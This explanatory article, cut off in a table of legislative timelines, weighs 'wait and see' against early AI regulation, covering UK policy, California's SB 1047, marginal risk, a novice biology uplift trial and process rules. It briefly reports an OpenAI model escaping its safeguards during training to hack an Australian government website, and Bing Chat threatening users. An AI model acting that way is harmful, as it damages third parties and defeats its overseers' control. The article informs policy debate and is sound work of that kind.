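# "Wait and see" in AI regulation and its effect on agreements to suspend dangerous research

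## What waiting and acting early mean in AI regulation

"Wait and see" in AI regulation is the policy of holding back new binding rules until there is more evidence about the technology's harms. The alternative is pre-emptive regulation, in which a government adopts binding rules before anyone has observed the harm they address. The choice is hardest when a government, or a group of AI laboratories, suspects that a line of research is dangerous but cannot prove it. An immediate halt might needlessly stop useful work, and a hurried rule might miss the actual hazard. Waiting is also risky, because the proof may be an accident, or may come when too many people depend on the technology for anyone to change it.

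The British government was in roughly this position at the end of November 2026, with a suspicion from a credible source but no proof. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Part of the worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Burnham said this had "come a lot closer in recent months".

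### Three policies under one name

People use "wait and see" for at least three policies, and an argument against one of them often leaves the others standing.

A government may want no AI rules. US President Donald Trump came close to this position in September 2026, when he posted that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president. His position is hard to describe as waiting, because he named no finding about AI that would lead him to regulate it.

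A government may also rely on its existing laws to regulate AI. An employer who rejects applicants with a biased program can break equality law even if no statute mentions AI. But existing law may not reach the people who could fix the problem. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) describes a hypothetical accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool. The toolmaker had built it on a model that a foreign company had trained on biased employment data. When a rejected applicant claims discrimination, it can be hard to hold anyone except the accountancy firm liable under equality law.

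Finally, a government may gather evidence before it adopts binding limits. It pays for testing and research, asks companies for voluntary commitments, and promises to legislate when it knows more. Most serious defences of waiting support this policy, because its supporters can argue that delay has option value, which is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a decision open until more is known. But a government that waits in this way has to say what evidence would end the wait. It also has to say which rules it is holding back, since a duty to test and report is a much smaller step than a limit on what companies may build.

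### The Collingridge dilemma, the pacing problem and precaution

David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described the underlying difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects, because many appear only with wide use. By the time the effects are plain, firms have invested in the technology and users have arranged their work around it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

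In AI policy, those who favour waiting can cite Collingridge's point that little is known about a technology's effects early on, and those who favour early rules can cite his point that the technology is hard to control later. His own remedy fits neither camp very well. He recommended "intelligent trial and error", in which decisions stay decentralised, changes come in small steps, and designers keep the technology flexible so that people learn quickly and mistakes do little damage. He also advised against technologies whose design makes this impossible. On his view, whether people could still correct a mistake matters more than whether anyone has proved harm.

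The pacing problem is a simpler complaint about speed. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes wrote that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The Collingridge dilemma is a different problem, because a parliament that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem but still wouldn't know, early on, what to put in them. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who wrote on the subject at the Mercatus Center in Virginia, has nonetheless called the dilemma little more than a restatement of the pacing problem. The slowness of lawmaking also doesn't settle whether to wait. Legislators might start early because drafting takes years, or hold back because they expect the law to be out of date by the time it takes effect.

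People who want early action usually appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Under the strong form, developers must prove that an innovation will cause no harm before anyone may adopt it. Thierer, who opposes the principle, words the strong form to cover harm to any individual, group, law, norm or tradition. Probably few of the principle's supporters would accept that wording.

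The difference matters because the best-known objections apply mainly to the strong form. The writer Kevin Kelly complained that the principle is biased against anything new because it holds every innovation to a higher standard, and the philosopher Max More complained that it is good only for stopping progress. Neither objection is strong against the Rio wording, which removes one excuse for delay but leaves a government free to do nothing where the threat is small or reversible, or where every available measure costs too much.

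### The stages of a frontier model

How much a government loses by waiting depends partly on when it could still intervene. An intervention point is a stage, from research to widespread use, at which someone has the power and the time to stop or change an AI system. A frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, goes through five stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who can stop or change the system |
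|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff, increasingly with help from AI systems, devise methods and try them in small experiments | The laboratory; outsiders may not know that the work exists |
| Training | The company runs large computing clusters to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | The company, and in principle whoever supplies its chips and computing power |
| Use inside the company | Staff test the model and put it to work, for example on code or research, before any customer has it | The company; outside testers only where the company or the law lets them in |
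| Release | Customers use the model on the company's servers, or the company publishes the weights for anyone to download | The company can withdraw a model that it hosts; nobody can recall published weights |
| Spread | Other firms and public bodies build services on the model, and copies circulate | Many firms and regulators, each for its own part |

The stages overlap in practice. A company may keep training a model that its staff already use, and may use that model in research to develop the next one.

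An AI model can cause harm well before its release. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered that model at the time.

In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up several of these stages in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British law and policy. They include weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company, no requirement for safety evidence before release, no power to restrict or halt deployment, and poor safeguards for irreversible releases. None of the ten headings concerns research as such, which is the earliest stage and the one that a suspension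 would have to reach.

### Suspending research and regulating products

A suspension, or moratorium, is an agreed or ordered halt to a line of research, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. A regulator of medicines or cars has a finished product to examine and a seller to hold responsible, and can allow the sale on conditions. Those who suspend research must instead define an activity, by its method or its aim, before anyone knows what it will produce. Researchers can get around a definition that is too narrow by carrying on under another name, while one that is too wide also stops harmless work and perhaps safety research.

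Verifying a suspension is also harder than testing a product, because someone has to establish that people are not privately doing a certain kind of work on computers that serve many other purposes. And a suspension has a particular drawback for anyone who wants decisions to follow the evidence, because the research it stops might have shown whether the danger was real.

A suspension, however, can come early enough to prevent a hazard that arises inside the laboratory. It does not always need a legislature, since laboratories can agree among themselves to suspend research.

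Halting one model is a smaller step than halting a direction of research, because the company's staff can use the same methods in the next model. The UK government raised the smaller step in 2024, when it asked whether there are conditions in which it would be right to pause the development of "specific systems". It listed this among the questions that still needed wider consensus and did not answer it.

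### Britain's declared policy of waiting

The UK government openly chose to wait before legislating on AI, arguing in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, that rushing to legislate risked placing undue burdens on businesses. It set out five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the means to contest a decision) and asked existing regulators to apply them without any new statutory duty. It expected to later add a duty on regulators to take account of the principles, but said it would not do so if monitoring showed that the system worked without one.

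The policy combined reliance on existing law with a promise to gather evidence. It also targeted the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach that works well enough for a recruitment tool but gives a regulator very little power over research.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with his own AI bill, gave the policy its familiar label in a 2024 Computer Weekly interview, *Lord Holmes*. "Wait and see is not an appropriate response", he said, because AI decisions in recruitment and higher education were already harming people, often without their knowledge. This is a good argument against leaving AI to existing law, but it concerns harms that have already happened and does not settle what to do about a research danger that nobody has yet observed.

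In its 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the UK government was more exact about what it would wait for before legislating. It accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, "once understanding of risk has matured". It would consider binding measures only if existing mitigations were no longer adequate, existing legal powers were not enough, and it had identified targeted measures that would reduce the risk. It would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. Even then, ministers would need confidence that a law would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

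All of these conditions must be met, so doubt about any one of them prolongs the wait. None of them includes a date or a measurable level of danger. Ministers suggested thresholds based on computing power and test results, but to decide which developers a future law would cover, not when to pass it. The approach is also hard to reconcile with the weak precautionary principle, because it treats incomplete understanding as a reason to postpone. A defender could answer that the Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures, and that nobody can tell which measures are cost-effective without first understanding the risk.

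The government gave the job of supplying that understanding to the AI Safety Institute, which it set up in 2023 and later renamed the AI Security Institute. The Institute tests models but has no regulatory powers, and its access depends on the companies' goodwill. A law firm's note on Mondaq in September 2026 said Anthropic had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, a first for a major model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that testing resumed in October and blamed the interruption on the Trump administration, which it said had blocked access by testers outside the United States. Whichever explanation is right, the Institute had no legal right to insist on testing, and a policy of gathering evidence is hard to carry out when the companies that hold the evidence can withhold it.

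By October 2026 ministers were speaking differently. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that month, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, ITPro reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

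The UK government has advanced one binding measure. On 19 October it tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Commentators disagree about how much the amendment does. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Miller, of the firm HelmGuard, describes it in the opinion piece *Cyber security* as a power to gather information after someone has lost control of an AI agent, and thinks it too weak. Even on Smith's reading, the amendment falls short of a power to suspend research.

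A month after the government tabled the amendment, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Burnham had acknowledged by the end of November that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He announced a cabinet committee on AI and said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at a summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's account of the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, mentioned only one bill, the cyber security bill, which Parliament had yet to pass.

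## The case for waiting before regulating

The British white paper defended waiting mainly on the grounds that early laws would burden businesses. Opponents of a Californian bill, SB 1047, made a fuller case in 2024. Most of their arguments count only against substantive rules, which limit what developers may build, train or release. A few also count against process rules, which only require developers to register, test, document or report.

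### SB 1047 and the wrong target

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies that supplied the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used that system in a high-risk setting.

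Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had raised a related problem in an August 2024 letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Under the bill, firms were to follow guidance from industry and the federal standards agency, but nobody had yet written it. Developers also had no standardised test to establish with confidence that a system could cause a "critical harm", though the bill's liability provisions depended on one. Lofgren saw little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties, but ample evidence that AI already caused discrimination and spread misinformation. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

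Newsom complained that a size threshold misses small dangerous models and covers harmless uses of large ones. Legislators could fix both problems by regulating models according to what they can do, but only if someone can measure that, and Lofgren argued that nobody yet could. This is a good reason to delay a rule whose penalties depend on that measurement, but not to delay rules that would help produce it, and Lofgren herself supported the bill's whistleblower protections.

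Newsom's interest in how people use a system also leaves a gap, because rules on use do not cover harm done during training, such as when the OpenAI model hacked the Australian website.

Neither politician defended inaction. Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and said that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. He wanted any law on catastrophic risk to draw on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading, though he did not say what finding would justify one. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren added that the federal government should handle the issue, which is an objection only to California acting.

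### Laws that are hard to change

A badly aimed rule does more damage the longer it takes to correct. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that legislation is much harder to correct quickly than a company's own policy. He drew on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that sets safety requirements for future models. If a company fixes them in advance, he wrote, requirements that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. He said this had happened at Anthropic several times. Will Rinehart, a policy analyst, has made the same point formally, in terms of the option value of waiting.

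Amodei describes his own company's experience first-hand, although the 95% figure looks more like an illustration than a measurement. He gives no example of an AI law that stayed in force after it stopped being useful. The argument is also weaker against a statute that sets an aim and lets a regulator revise the detailed requirements, or one that expires unless legislators renew it. The slow legislative process that makes bad laws hard to repeal also delays good ones, as Amodei himself complains.

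### The benefits that early rules might cost

Smaller companies can build products on advanced models because bigger companies publish those models. Lofgren expected developers to stop publishing if the law held them liable for what others did with their models. She also thought the bill's compulsory off switch would deter entrepreneurs, who would not build a business on a system its developer could shut down at any time. Other opponents objected in R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* that developers would have to guarantee against certain kinds of misuse. They equated this requirement with the precautionary principle, and it does resemble the principle's strong form.

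Lofgren's one real example was Meta's decision not to release some of its advanced models in Europe, which she attributed to Europe's precautionary rules. The example suggests that regulation can deprive people of a product, but it does not show how much Europeans lost. A company might also withhold a product partly to put pressure on regulators.

In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, stressed benefits that AI has already brought, citing cars that drive more safely than humans and computer systems that diagnose better than doctors. Both examples come from fields that governments regulate heavily, so they are weak evidence that regulation prevents such benefits.

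A ban on publishing a model could hurt every firm that would have built on it, whereas a duty to report test results mainly takes up some of the developer's staff time. Lost benefits are therefore a serious objection to many substantive rules but a minor one to most process rules. Lofgren's own evidence fits this distinction, since a federal report she cited from July 2024 advised the government not to restrict openly published models for the time being, but to monitor them actively in case risks appeared.

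### The influence of large companies

Casado also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Even without lobbying, rules can favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up cannot. In a16z's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, he and two colleagues added that uncertainty about future rules already discourages open-source releases and gives well-resourced firms an advantage. They would regulate harmful uses and leave development alone until people understand AI's risks better, partly because they expect rules on development to be easy to evade and soon out of date.

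The positions companies took on SB 1047 don't fit this theory very well. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). If the largest developers had expected the bill to shut out competitors, more of them would probably have backed it. The suspicion has persisted, though. When Amodei called for stricter rules in 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. Casado's firm invests in technology companies, so it also has a stake in the outcome.

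Process rules also impose fixed costs, and even paperwork burdens a small firm more than a large one. Legislators can exempt small firms, and SB 1047 similarly covered only the most expensive models. But Newsom gave that limit as a reason for his veto. Covering small but dangerous models would meet his objection, but it would impose costs on some of the firms that Casado wants to protect.

Waiting is also unlikely to reduce the influence of large companies. They may be richer and better connected in five years, and a legislature that waits for an accident will probably write its law more hastily than one that starts beforehand.

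### Probabilities of catastrophe

Some people argue that AI should be restricted early because it has a substantial probability of causing human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) replies that nobody has a sound way to estimate that probability.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to provide such an estimate. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by using physics to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. Estimates of the risk from AI therefore rest on forecasters' judgement, and they vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median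 estimate of the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters put it close to zero.

Forecasters' records on other questions are not enough to decide whom to believe about a rare risk, because scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate such risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below ε, set at 1%. The two differ only on events less likely than ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. Under the common logarithmic scoring rule, their expected scores on those events differ by roughly ε, so the gap over all events is about ε². Random variation in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so making it smaller than this gap takes around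 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

A government might use these numbers to justify stopping AI development, because even a 1% risk to billions of lives means a very high expected death toll. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They think governments should refuse to restrict AI development but adopt policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. This position allows many process rules but excludes suspending research out of fear of extinction.

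A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If the risk is so hard to estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase it. They write in a note that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a political principle, and someone who gives more weight to safety can reject it without making any mistake about probability. The essay's test for good policies is also so strict that fire insurance would fail it, because the premium is wasted if the risk of fire is negligible.

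Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI. But in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he points out that policymakers can handle uncertainty in ways other than asking experts for probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is powerful against a law that rests on a single forecast, but much weaker against one that responds to what testers have seen a model do.

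### Marginal risk

Casado mainly proposes that regulators first establish AI's marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a criminal can use a search engine to find the same instructions an AI system would give, restricting the AI system does little for safety.

Casado credited the idea of marginal risk to leading academics, and a group of 17 had recommended it five days before the SB 1047 veto. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) asked researchers to assess the additional risk that AI poses compared with existing technologies such as search engines. Casado instead defined marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy", and he thought governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand it. The two definitions give different results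 when AI makes an old crime much more common. Fraud with a cloned voice is still fraud, so it may not be a marginal risk under Casado's definition, whereas Bommasani and colleagues would count the increase.

Any measurement of marginal risk also depends on the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices spent five hours on a written plan for a dangerous biological task. The trial compared Reflection's new model with Kimi K3, a rival model, rather than with having no AI. This is a sensible way to test whether one more release increases the risk, but if every developer compares its model with the previous one, each increase can look small even as the total becomes large. The trial was also too small to give a statistically significant result, so it only weakly supports Reflection's conclusion that neither model gave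 novices material help.

Bommasani and colleagues wanted strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy, and noted that the computing-power thresholds in American and European rules had no solid evidence behind them. While this research went on, they nevertheless favoured transparency requirements and suggested a registry of capable models. They also wanted early warning through laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities before release and reports of misuse afterwards. They proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses, so that people who disagreed about how likely a danger was could agree on what to do if it appeared. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noticed that the blueprint resembled trigger commitments, which are promises or rules fixed in advance that a stated safeguard applies once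 a stated threshold is crossed.

In July 2025, the same 17 researchers and three others took a firmer position. They recommended that governments require major AI companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, and that the law protect outsiders who test models in good faith. They also warned that people have sometimes used the call for evidence as an excuse for inaction.

This group therefore does not support Casado's whole position. He would delay new kinds of regulation until researchers understand the marginal risk, whereas the group wants some new rules to help researchers understand it. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, is closer to Casado. In an a16z podcast, he argued that governments are rushing to regulate a technology they do not yet understand, and that existing laws may already deal with many of its risks. If he is right about existing laws, his argument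 counts against new process rules as well as substantive ones.

### False alarms and the novice biology trial

People who favour waiting can point to warnings that came to little. Casado said many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was too dangerous to release, yet companies had since run far more powerful models for years with what he called minimal effects on the threat landscape. He said many also feared that deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images, would distort the 2024 US presidential election, but he had not seen a single meaningful example of this.

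Two cases cannot show how often such warnings are wrong, especially when an opponent of new regulation chose them and did not count the warnings that came true. He was also writing in December 2024, eighteen months before Amodei argued that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks.

A laboratory experiment gives better evidence for caution. Language models had outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, which led to fears that they would help amateurs do dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with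 the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Only 5.2% of the AI group did (4 of 77 people), compared with 6.6% of the internet group (5 of 76), a difference that chance could easily explain. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would complete the tasks with AI and 12% without it.

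The AI group did lead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. In that group, 68.8% of members successfully grew cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have been no help or may have more than doubled the success rate.

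The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were novices using models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) discusses the trial alongside a study of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review also says that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do.

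The result is a good reason not to treat a high test score as proof that a model will help an amateur in a laboratory. It is much less informative about current models. Evidence of this kind also takes a long time to gather. The participants received newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the trial was over, and the results came out six months after it ended. A government that waits for such trials will usually get results for models older than those in use.

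### Why Anthropic stopped waiting

Amodei's essay explains why Anthropic supported only limited laws at first and why he now wants more. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei writes, the company already thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But it did not know exactly what form these risks would take, or how best to test for and reduce them. A law written then could easily have imposed pointless requirements and missed the main dangers, so he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047.

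Anthropic supported laws that would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Legislators could later use this information to write narrower, better-aimed rules. The company backed SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025, and a similar bill in Illinois in early 2026. It also supported controls on chip exports, but no substantive limits on what American developers could build.

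By June 2026 he thought this phase was over, mainly because of what Claude Mythos Preview had shown about cybersecurity. He now wants mandatory independent testing of models above a certain level of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. The government could block deployment of a model if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger. This is a substantive rule, and it uses a size threshold like the one Newsom disliked, but only to decide which models need testing.

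He still wants to wait before going further. He says governments may need harsher measures if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, but "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". The essay does not propose a power to stop training or research.

This is a more defensible way to wait than most, because Anthropic supported rules that would produce the evidence it was waiting for. But the essay mentions no measurable threshold the company had set in advance for ending the wait. Amodei decided it was time to stop waiting after seeing what his own company's model could do, and another executive could have seen the same results and kept waiting. He also fears that the steps governments have begun to take are "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

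## The case that waiting delays safeguards

Amodei could judge when to stop waiting because his company had built and tested the model that worried him. A government usually has much less information. Opponents of waiting argue that the evidence a government wants may never reach it unless the law requires someone to produce and share it. They also argue that a law becomes binding only long after legislators decide to act, and that proof of a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

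### Why evidence may not arrive on its own

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept the use of evidence but argue that the existing evidence about AI is skewed, so a government that acts only on what people already know will keep missing the same kinds of harm.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, users of Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI search assistant, found that it sometimes turned aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft worked to fix the problem but never published a report on how it had arisen, although other researchers could have learned from one. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid written records. Casper and colleagues quote a lawyers' guide which warns that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help someone who sues the company. A firm that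 looks for dangers and records them can therefore be worse off than one that does not look.

Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group and can check whether the training worked. Subtler bias, in the words and ideas that the model associates with the group, survives this training and is harder to detect. Tests designed to measure harmlessness can also mislead. A review that Casper and colleagues cite found that many of these tests mostly reflected a model's general capability.

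Unprecedented failures are the hardest case because there is no record of them beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say these successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a one in ten chance of failing on each launch would still complete nine launches in a row about 39% of the time.

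All the biases that Casper and colleagues list tend to hide harm, but others may exaggerate it. Safety researchers can gain attention from alarming results, and the experts who made predictions about the novice biology trial expected AI to help far more than it did. The argument therefore shows that a lack of evidence is a poor reason for confidence when few people have looked, or when those who looked had reasons to keep quiet, but it does not establish that AI is more dangerous than the evidence suggests.

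### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Much AI research comes from companies that regulation would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues fear that the industry could use its influence over research to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did. They draw on *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, which describes how industries did this by promoting biased science and insisting that there was not yet enough evidence to act.

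Casper and colleagues print three statements without naming the speakers. A cancer doctor made one to the US Congress in 1965, during the debate on tobacco. Fred Singer made another in 1990, in a paper against action on climate change. The third comes from the 2024 letter in which Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047. All three call for better evidence before the government acts, and they are hard to tell apart. The paper also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who helped run the company's campaign of denial and later broke with it. He wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

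They extend the suspicion to Bommasani and colleagues, noting that five of the 17 authors had company ties that their article did not disclose. The group later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them.

However, someone a company pays to call the evidence thin may still be right, and people who honestly believe it is thin will use much the same words. The comparison also relies on cases in which the doubters turned out to be wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing a finding, whereas nobody has made a comparable finding about catastrophic harm from AI.

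The ozone layer may be a better comparison. Oreskes and Conway write that scientists predicted damage to it before anyone had detected any, and that the prediction led people to look for it. This supports looking for evidence early, though not necessarily imposing restrictions early.

When a company reports no danger but holds the evidence and gains from delay, its assurance is less trustworthy and the government has a reason to check it. But not all AI companies have behaved like tobacco companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although they did not write on their employers' behalf.

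### Process rules as a source of evidence

If evidence is missing because companies have little reason to produce it, a legislature can require them to. This is why Casper and colleagues separate process rules from substantive ones. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it strengthens the case for process rules, because a government that knows little has more to learn from what companies report, and loses little if the reports reveal nothing important.

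The same reasoning answers part of Newsom's objection to size thresholds. A badly chosen computing-power threshold can stop harmless work if it triggers a ban, but if it triggers only a duty to register, some companies fill in unnecessary forms. Neither kind of rule resolves Newsom's worry about small, dangerous models.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures. The first is a government institute that would study risks and evaluate AI systems. Nine more would require developers to document their work by registering frontier models, including those they do not plan to release, and reporting on matters such as risk assessments, security, computing power and shutdown procedures. At least one assessment would have to come from an independent body. Of two further measures, one would give regulators the full documents and the public redacted versions, and the other would let courts compare a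 defendant's safety records with those of other developers. The remaining three are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of incidents.

Letting courts compare developers' records would directly address the lawyers' advice to write nothing down, because a company with thin records would look careless beside its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues surveyed in February 2025 had given its courts this power. By their count, the EU had adopted nine of the 15 measures in full and five in part, while Britain had adopted one, its AI institute.

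Anderljung and colleagues recommended registration and reporting in 2023 because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected. They wanted rules to cover models that could have such capabilities, not only models known to have them, since many safeguards have to be in place before anyone knows whether a model has them. They conceded that this definition was not precise enough for a law. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, adds that even if current safety tests were worthless, that would be a reason only against substantive requirements, not against reporting, because legislators would still need the reports to write better requirements later.

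Some people who are wary of stricter rules agree. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

Process rules cannot supply every kind of evidence, though. Incident reports can reveal near misses, but they give no warning when a failure occurs without a near miss first. A company also can't report a danger that nobody knows how to test for. The rules therefore address selective disclosure better than they address the problem that Challenger illustrates.

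### How long four AI laws took

Even a government with all the evidence it wants needs time to turn that evidence into a binding duty. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force more than three years later (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). California was quicker with SB 53, which was introduced in January 2025 and signed that September (Plural, *Artificial intelligence models*). It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

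New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and companies must comply from January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Anthropic was backing the bill in 2025, so at least a year will have passed between when it was proposed and when companies must comply.

The start of Illinois's SB 315 is harder to date. A bill with that number existed from January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech", but legislators later replaced its whole text with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The fairer starting point is probably 3 February 2026, when BillTrack50's *IL SB3312* records the introduction of a separate bill with the Act's name. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety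 Law* (2026) explains that its duties begin in two stages.

| Law | Proposed | Became law | Duties bind | Delay from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 1 August 2024 (entry into force) | In stages after entry into force | More than 39 months |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Just under 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 or earlier | 27 March 2026 (final text) | 1 January 2027 | More than 12 months |
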